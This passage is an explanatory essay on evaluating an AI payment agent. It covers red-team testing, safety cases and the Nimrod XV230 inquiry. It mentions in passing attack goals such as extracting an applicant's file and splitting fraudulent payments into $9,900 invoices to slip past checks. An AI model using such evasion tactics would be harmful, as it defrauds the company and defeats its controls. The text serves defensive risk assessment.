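A company can't list every such harm in advance, but it can look for them without relying on the list. It could give testers a goal, such as getting an applicant's file out of the bank, and let them choose the method. It could also ask the staff who used to do the agent's job what they worried about. A finance clerk would probably think of the $9,900 invoices within minutes.

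### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and military aviation use safety cases, which start from the harm instead of the list of controls. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It consists of a main claim, smaller claims that together would make the main claim true, and evidence for each smaller claim.

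For the payment agent, the main claim might be that fraudulent payments will cost the company less than $50,000 a year. It could rest on four smaller claims:

- The agent can pay only through the bank's transfer system.
- The software detects small payments that add up to a large one.
- Managers reject most fake invoices.
- The company reruns its tests before each change of model.

The clean attestation for November would not directly support any of these claims. It shows that managers approved the payments, while the third claim is about how they respond to fakes. A reader of the safety case could see that gap, because the argument has a place for the missing evidence.

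The structure also shows how doubts add up. If each of the four claims has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

so an argument made of convincing parts can still leave a one-in-five chance that something in it is wrong. One failed claim doesn't always make the system unsafe, but it removes part of the reason for thinking it safe.

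Safety cases are as vulnerable to box-ticking as any other document. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel igniting on an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft type had a safety case that had missed this danger.

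Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Passages reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* call the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became largely a paperwork exercise. The review concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is a hindsight judgement about one accident, and it doesn't show how often careful safety cases prevent accidents.

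A company whose agent has run for a year without a known incident could just as easily make the assumption that misled the Nimrod team. The people who write a safety case usually work for the organisation that wants to use the system, and they begin with the conclusion they hope to reach. They can collect evidence for every claim they thought of and still miss a hazard, such as the hot pipe on the Nimrod. A safety case is also harder to check than a list of controls, because the reader has to follow the argument and know enough about the system to notice what is missing.

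A company can reduce these risks by giving the case to a reviewer whose job is to prove it wrong, and by withdrawing any claim whose evidence comes from an earlier version of the agent. In the payment case, the reviewer could start with the claim about managers, since a few fake invoices would test it within weeks.
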